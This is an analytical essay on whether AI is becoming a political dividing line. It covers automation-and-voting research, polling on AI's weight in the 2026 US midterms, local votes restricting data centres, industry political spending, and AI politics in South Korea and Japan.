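Forecasts of sudden replacement depend on AI that does not exist yet. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how much such answers depend on wording. The survey is three years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

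Recent forecasts give shorter timelines but are no more certain. After agents failed his three tasks in February 2026, Ho predicted that they would succeed by the end of the decade. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not.

That month the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was "almost" human-level, meaning nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick says this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

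## Whether voters and parties are dividing over AI

AI has not yet noticeably affected most workers' pay or job security, so elections offer little direct evidence of how they would react if it did. There is more evidence from industrial robots, which have changed how people vote in Europe and the United States over the past three decades, although hardly any politician has campaigned on robots.

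### Robots and the radical right

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied how robots had affected individual voters. Someone's present job may not show this effect, since a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now stack shelves because the plant needs fewer people. They therefore estimated which job each person would probably have held before the robots came, how easily a machine could do that job, and how quickly robots were arriving in the region. Across 13 West European countries, people more exposed by this measure showed more support for the radical right, according to Gallego and Kurer's (2022) review of the field, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*.

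Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied places instead of people and found that Donald Trump did significantly better in 2016 in American labour markets with more exposure to robots. They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if that exposure had not grown in the years before the election. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost any influence on voters there could have made the same difference. The result also depends heavily on one industry, because car makers use more than 70% of the robots in the standard data.

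Gallego and Kurer report similar results from Sweden, Italy and several comparisons between countries. They conclude that the most consistent finding is that people who lose from new technology turn against the political establishment, and towards the radical right in particular. These people are mostly men with middle incomes who do routine work in factories and offices.

Kurer's own research, which followed people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over time, found that the workers who moved to the populist right were mainly those who still had their threatened jobs. Those who had lost or left such jobs leaned left or did not vote. Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024), in *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, estimate that this second group was 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. They trace the populist vote largely to fear of losing social status, which people can feel without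 losing income.

That may explain why researchers disagree about whether welfare spending helps. Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas found that unemployment did not raise support for the far right in countries with generous benefits and strong job protection. Jane Gingrich found that generous early retirement and labour regulation made no difference to how workers exposed to automation voted. Benefits replace lost wages, but they do little for a clerk who is still employed and thinks his job is becoming worthless.

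If AI follows this pattern, the people who change their votes would be office workers who still have their jobs. German firms that adopted robots kept most of their existing workers and hired fewer young ones, and American firms seem to have done much the same in AI-exposed occupations since 2022.

### Why the machines escape blame

Few of these voters blamed robots. Gallego and Kurer suggest that workers attribute their decline to immigration and foreign trade instead, even though economists generally think technology removed more middle-wage jobs than either did. Automation is hard to see because a firm can install a machine and not replace the people who retire. A conflict with outsiders also makes a more compelling story than a change in production methods, and politicians who gain votes by talking about immigration have no reason to correct the mistake. Gallego and Kurer still treat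 this misattribution as a hypothesis, though survey evidence points towards it.

Parties did little to fill the gap. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll's *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* found that British manifestos gave little space to digital technology, which the Conservatives mentioned mainly as a business opportunity. In the United States, Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on jobs lost to automation, but dropped out after the second contest. So robots added voters to one side of a division over immigration and nationhood, which also had other causes.

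Voters may find AI harder to overlook than industrial robots. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot knows which product replaced her, and the heads of AI companies have warned of mass job losses. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours light regulation, reports that in exit polls in November 2026, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. Nobody ran such polls about industrial robots in 2016, but they seem unlikely to have produced similar figures.

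### The people who gain

Workers who gain from technology also vote, and they outnumber those who lose from it. Gallego and colleagues followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and matched them with their industries' investment in computers and software. Where investment grew, workers with middle or high levels of education earned more and became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives, and to support whichever party was in government. The study compares each person with themselves in earlier years, so lasting differences between people cannot explain the result. Gallego and colleagues also found some evidence that unskilled workers in the same industries drifted towards right-wing populists.

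*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of American job advertisements to measure the share of local labour demand that came from AI jobs. It estimates how the surge in AI hiring after ChatGPT's release affected each county's vote in the 2024 presidential election compared with 2020. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between counties, added an estimated 3.4 percentage points to the Democrats' share of the vote. The gain was about 5 points in counties that leaned Republican and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

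Antoniades and colleagues attribute the Democrats' gain partly to educated newcomers who already leaned left, and partly to moderates who rewarded the party in the White House for a good local economy. If the second explanation is right, AI hiring would have helped Republicans under a Republican president. The effect seems too large, since a standard deviation in AI's share of vacancies is only about 0.1%. So few jobs could hardly change the mood of a county's voters, and AI job advertisements may partly reflect prosperity that had other causes. The researchers controlled for several of these, including trade with China and the pandemic. They also checked Google searches and concluded that knowledge of AI did not explain the votes. On their account, AI moved votes in the opposite direction from robots, though in both cases voters weren't thinking about the technology.

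### How many Americans voted on AI in 2026

Pollsters measured the salience of AI, or how much weight voters gave it, in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Their estimates range from under 1% to 56%.

In October the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, against 84% for the economy. In the exit polls, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one. Together these make the 56% in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. For the cost of living, the figures were 49% and 39%. HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* reports that AI and data centres came last of the five issues voters rated, behind government corruption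 and the war in Iran.

Other pollsters asked people to pick a single issue. Only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll in October named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The Cato Institute cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month in which fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, that the firm found after the election that AI had driven 1% of votes, the lowest share of any option it offered.

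| What voters had to decide | Source of the question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | Pew | 44% "very important" |
| How much of a factor was each of five issues? | Exit polls | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | NBC News | 3% |
| What is the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | *New York Times*/Siena | Under 1% |
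| What drove your vote? | Cygnal | 1% |
| Should this town limit data centres? | 41 local contests | Opponents won 40 |

Most of the spread comes from whether voters may give more than one answer. A voter might care most about her rent, then about corruption, then about a data centre planned nearby. In the exit poll she can call all three major factors, but if a pollster asks for one issue, she says rent. If every voter were like her, AI would score 100% on the exit poll and zero on the single-choice question.

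Rating questions have the opposite weakness, because voters can call any number of issues important. The 16 percentages in Pew's list add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI, at 44%, was slightly below the list's average of 51%. Single-choice questions are a better guide to what would make people change their vote, but they leave out every issue that isn't a voter's first choice.

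Pollsters also differed in what they asked about. Pew asked about AI alone, while the exit polls combined it with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills but indifferent to chatbots could reasonably answer yes in the exit polls and no to Pew. Gallup also combined the two, which ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change, according to the Cato Institute.

In a local ballot measure on data centres, voters decide that issue without weighing it against others, and a mild dislike counts as much as a strong one. This is how voters can reject data centres by four to one in towns where hardly anyone would name them as the country's main problem.

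### Did the issue change anyone's vote?

Voters may sincerely call AI a major factor in their choice even if they would have voted the same way without it. Those who rated AI and data centres highly were more likely to choose Democrats, but many were Democrats already, and people who have settled on a candidate tend to find reasons that fit. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) tried to allow for this with a national sample of 1,000 adults in August. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But a single survey can't show whether opposition to data centres came before the choice of candidate, and anger at Trump could have produced both.

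Several winners had campaigned on data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made opposition to them central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and called the Republican he defeated "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa proposed a moratorium on new projects and beat the sitting Republican governor, Greg Abbott. But Democrats also won in places where data centres hardly came up, and took control of both chambers of Congress. About four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll they wanted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

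Democrats whose advertising concentrated on data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to an analysis cited by Reason. The magazine attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to campaign on it. The evidence that the issue won seats is much weaker than the evidence that voters opposed data centres.

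### Forty of 41

The best count of the local votes comes from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures to limit or oppose data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring reviews of large projects.

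The 27 successful measures varied more than headlines about bans implied. Five were full bans and 12 were partial ones, some covering only the largest facilities. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month pauses. The rest set zoning rules, required a public vote or a financial guarantee, or only recorded an opinion. Nine of the 41 contests were non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the contests, including four about separate plots of land in the small city of Wilmington.

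The towns were not a random sample either. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so they tended to appear where opponents had already organised. Most of the more than 19,000 municipalities in the United States have never voted on a data centre. Still, 77% of voters in these contests sided against data centres, and in Sunbury and Perry, both in Ohio, the restrictions won 79% and 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

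The opposition also grew very fast. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the whole year. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier, including the mayor and vice mayor.

American voters can strongly favor one side of an issue without changing which party they vote for. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on the nuclear freeze supported it, yet all eight voted to re-elect Reagan two years later.

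### Opposition inside both parties

AI could become a political cleavage only if people on different sides of it ended up in different parties. At present, most people in both major American parties are on the same side, though not equally strongly.

| Share of each party's supporters (%) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Call AI very important to their vote (Pew) | 54 | 34 |
| Dislike leaders who support data centres nearby (Pew) | 75 | 44 |
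| Like leaders who support data centres nearby (Pew) | 5 | 14 |
| Oppose data centres in their community (Talking Points Memo) | 76 | 52 |

The 20-point partisan gap on AI's importance is only the ninth largest among the 16 issues Pew asked about. The gap is 51 points for the environment and climate, and 56 for investigations into Trump. 42% of Republicans neither like nor dislike a leader who backs local data centres, almost as many as dislike one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

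Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the only good result for Republicans in that poll. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research poll taken after the election gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group that wanted Democrats to campaign on the subject, commissioned that poll. The two results need not conflict, because a voter might trust Republicans to keep ahead of China in AI and Democrats to keep a data centre away from her well.

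Party leaders may still divide their voters over AI. Trump told Americans that anyone who wanted "squalor" should go without a data centre, and from January he will face a Democratic Congress in which some members want to pause AI development. Environmental protection became divisive in this way. In the early 1990s large majorities of both parties wanted stricter environmental laws, but over the next two decades Republican voters followed their leaders away from that position. If the same happens with AI, the division will be deep but will follow existing party lines.

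### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors have spent heavily to keep AI from becoming a partisan fight. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its groups have supported candidates from both parties. Anthropic took a different side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. In Ohio, leading AI firms put millions into races on both sides, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

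Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, which Mother Jones describes as the most any individual has given in one election cycle. He was on the losing side in 2026, but most of the Republicans' problems that year had nothing to do with him. He also has many political aims besides AI, so only part of that sum can be counted as spending on AI politics.

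Industry spending was least effective where voters could decide directly. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The group is an interested party, but even a much smaller advantage would have bought very little, given the results. The effect of spending on candidates is harder to judge. A group that supports both parties can choose people who were likely to win anyway, so a long list of victories would be better evidence of skill at picking winners than of public support for AI. Such spending can buy access to politicians after the election. It also gives politicians in both parties a reason not to make AI the issue that divides them, which makes a cleavage less likely to form.

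### Electricity, water and land

Much of the anger at data centres would exist even if they did not run AI. WVXU's reporters in Ohio heard mainly about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water and officials who negotiated in secret. Many of the measures reflect these complaints. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common kind capped a facility's demand for power, typically at 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes use. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

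The survey in Talking Points Memo asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, in 28% of answers. Quality of life came up in 15%, distrust of AI and its makers in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing worry about AI's effect on the environment.

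However, asking people about data centres invites answers about the buildings themselves. Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered whether the centres would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard from people who felt that the world was changing too fast for them to control. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had just begun. No ballot let them vote on those fears, but a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that ordinary voters can refuse, just as a threshing machine was something farm labourers could break in 1830.

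The council of the Dutch town of Zeewolde approved an enormous data centre for Meta in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the local elections three months later, a party that opposed the project became the largest on the council, and Meta abandoned the plan that summer. The residents' complaints about farmland and electricity closely resembled those in Ohio in 2026. This suggests that much of the American opposition would have arisen over any building of that size and electricity use.

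The companies are about to test how much of the opposition they can win over with concessions. After the election, a trade group called Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be open about projects, invest in host towns and avoid straining local power and water, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she objects to tax breaks and to how little say the public has had, not to AI in general. Opponents like her could accept a deal, but lower electricity bills would not help people who fear for their careers.

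### Voters outside the United States

American attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to attitudes elsewhere. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Concern alone does not divide voters, but a large movement against AI is unlikely to form soon in a country where few people are concerned.

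In South Korea's presidential election of June 2025, the winner, Lee Jae-myung, promised 100 trillion won of investment in AI (then worth more than $70 billion), and his main conservative opponent also promised to make the country an AI power. They competed over who would do it better, as parties usually do on a valence issue.

Japan has the closest thing to a successful party defined by AI, and the party supports the technology. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025. It wants to use AI and other software to make government faster and more open to the public. Anno won a seat in the upper house that July, and the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Part of its appeal had little to do with technology, since it favoured cutting social insurance contributions rather than consumption tax, which most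 of its rivals were offering to cut. No Japanese party of any size has yet formed to oppose AI.

Evidence on robots suggests that, in Western Europe, existing populist parties are best placed to win votes from people who lose their work to AI. They already have organisations, seats and a story about who is to blame. It is unclear whether they would make AI part of that story, since parties such as the Alternative for Germany have built their support on opposition to immigration and would gain little by shifting some of the blame to AI.

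### Signs of a lasting division

A cleavage requires parties or organised factions that agree internally about AI and keep their followers from one election to the next. Emanuele and Marino's index depends on both votes won and how few voters switch sides, so by that standard even a lopsided election cannot establish a new division on its own. Three or four consecutive elections in which AI separated the same groups of people would be much better evidence.

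Electoral rules will affect the form a division over AI takes. Japan elects part of both houses from party lists, so Team Mirai could win seats with a few per cent of the vote spread across the country. The Greens entered West Germany's parliament in 1983 under a similar system with 5.6%. In the United States, where a small party wins nothing unless it comes first somewhere, the division would appear inside the two main parties before it appeared between them. Candidates would win primaries because of their position on AI, and lose the next one if they changed it. Later, some Republicans who opposed data centres would begin voting for Democrats in races for Congress, which few did in 2026.

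The best test before the next national election is in Ohio. Conserve Ohio, the group whose model nine towns adopted in November, wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. A statewide vote would include voters in cities that want the tax revenue, building workers who want the jobs and many people who live nowhere near a proposed site. A narrow result with the parties on opposite sides would suggest that the issue was beginning to divide voters by party. A win by the margins seen in Sunbury and Perry would show broad agreement and might well end the argument in Ohio. Campaigners would then find out how many of their supporters still cared about AI once large data centres were banned.
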